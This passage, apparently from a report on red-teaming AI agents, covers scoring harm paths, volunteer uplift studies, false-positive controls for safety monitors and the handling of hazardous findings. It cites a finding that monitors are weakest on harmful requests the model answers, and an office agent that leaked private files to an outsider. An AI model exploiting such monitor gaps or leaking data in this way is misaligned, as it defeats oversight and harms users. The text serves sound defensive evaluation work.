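An open search will produce many paths to harm that would never work. Improv tested feasibility by building prototypes, but an AI developer can't safely do that for most serious harms, so experts have to judge feasibility instead. Each expert should score the paths alone before the group discusses them, and should rate how bad the outcome would be separately from how likely anyone is to attempt it. The experts should also write down their assumptions about attackers' aims so that other people can challenge them, because an assumption of this kind misled the FAA's analysts.

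The organiser can also test the experts by mixing in some paths known to work, such as past incidents with the details removed, and some known to fail. An expert who can't tell these apart should have little influence on how the other paths are judged.

A feasible path to harm matters more if the agent makes it easier. Goldstein and Sastry recommend measuring how well a system does the job, how reliably and at what cost, and comparing it with other methods, including a person working without AI. The cleanest way to make that last comparison is to randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the agent on a harmless task that needs the same skills, such as planning a complicated delivery.

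These experiments need many volunteers. If 12 of 40 volunteers succeed with the agent and 8 of 40 without it, the difference is 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 19 points either way. A study would need roughly 300 people in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably. Smaller studies can still detect large effects, but a finding of "no significant difference" among 80 volunteers does not prove that the agent adds nothing.

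Any safeguard the developer builds in response also needs a control for false positives. One approach is to fix the false-positive rate in advance so that monitors can be compared. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary conversations before measuring what it caught, and found that monitors were weakest on the harmful requests that the model would answer. However, a 1% rate would be far too high for a popular product.

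Ordinary conversations are also an easy control, because few of them resemble misuse. Islam and Surdeanu used a harder one, harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Versions of their guard wrongly flagged 1.6 to 40% of these, depending on model size and training data. They ran this check on guards trained on complete datasets, so it doesn't show whether the guard trained without four topics kept its scores by becoming more likely to flag text in general.

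The best control for improvised harm is to match each harmful path with an innocent task that uses the same tools in the same order. For the truck attack, the organiser could write a task about moving house. If a safeguard flags 80% of the harmful paths and 78% of the matching innocent tasks, it is reacting to the tools and barely distinguishes harmful uses from innocent ones.

### Keeping the results safe

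A successful search produces a list of attacks that no safeguard yet stops. The working notes are also dangerous, as are the transcripts if an AI model did the searching. The tests can also harm outsiders directly if the environment isn't sealed, a risk familiar from the UK AI Security Institute's exercise.

The simplest protection is to limit who sees what. Each tester needs to see only their own paths. A small review team has to see all the paths to group and score them. Engineers building a safeguard need to know which permissions and effects are involved, but seldom the target or the full plan. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that an independent body could develop good practice for sharing models with testers, for confidentiality agreements and for information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm.

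Complete secrecy also causes problems, because other developers can't fix a weakness they haven't heard of, and the public can't tell a thorough search from a token one. Without describing a single attack, a developer can publish how many people searched and from which trades, how many paths they found, how many mechanisms appeared only once, and what share the safeguards now block. The Good-Turing estimate requires only such counts. DARPA could have released figures like these for Improv at little risk.

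When other operators need to know about a mechanism, the developer can report the permissions the agent had, the missing check, the type of effect and the repair, while leaving out the objects, quantities, targets, wording and order of steps. For the office agent, the report might read: "An agent with access to private files reached an outsider through a feature that the operator had not classed as communication." Any operator could respond by reviewing which of its tools can send text to other people. Before releasing a report, the developer could ask a trusted reader who doesn't know the case to work out as much of the original path from it as they can.

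Computer security offers a partial model. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately and publish after an agreed period, often 90 days, by which time a fix should be available. This works for a flaw in an agent's permissions, which the operator can change, but works badly for a harmful use of an ordinary object, because nobody can modify every truck to prevent it. Waiting 90 days achieves nothing in that case, and the developer should tell only those who can act on the finding, such as the police, sellers or the owners of a vulnerable site.

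Some searches may not be worth doing. If testers are likely to find paths to harm that nobody could block without unacceptable drawbacks, a detailed record adds to the danger without protecting anyone. The organiser can reduce this risk by agreeing with testers beforehand when to stop, for example once they have shown that an agent's permissions could contribute to a certain kind of harm. That is often enough information to design a limit on the permissions, so the testers don't need to write the rest of the plan.
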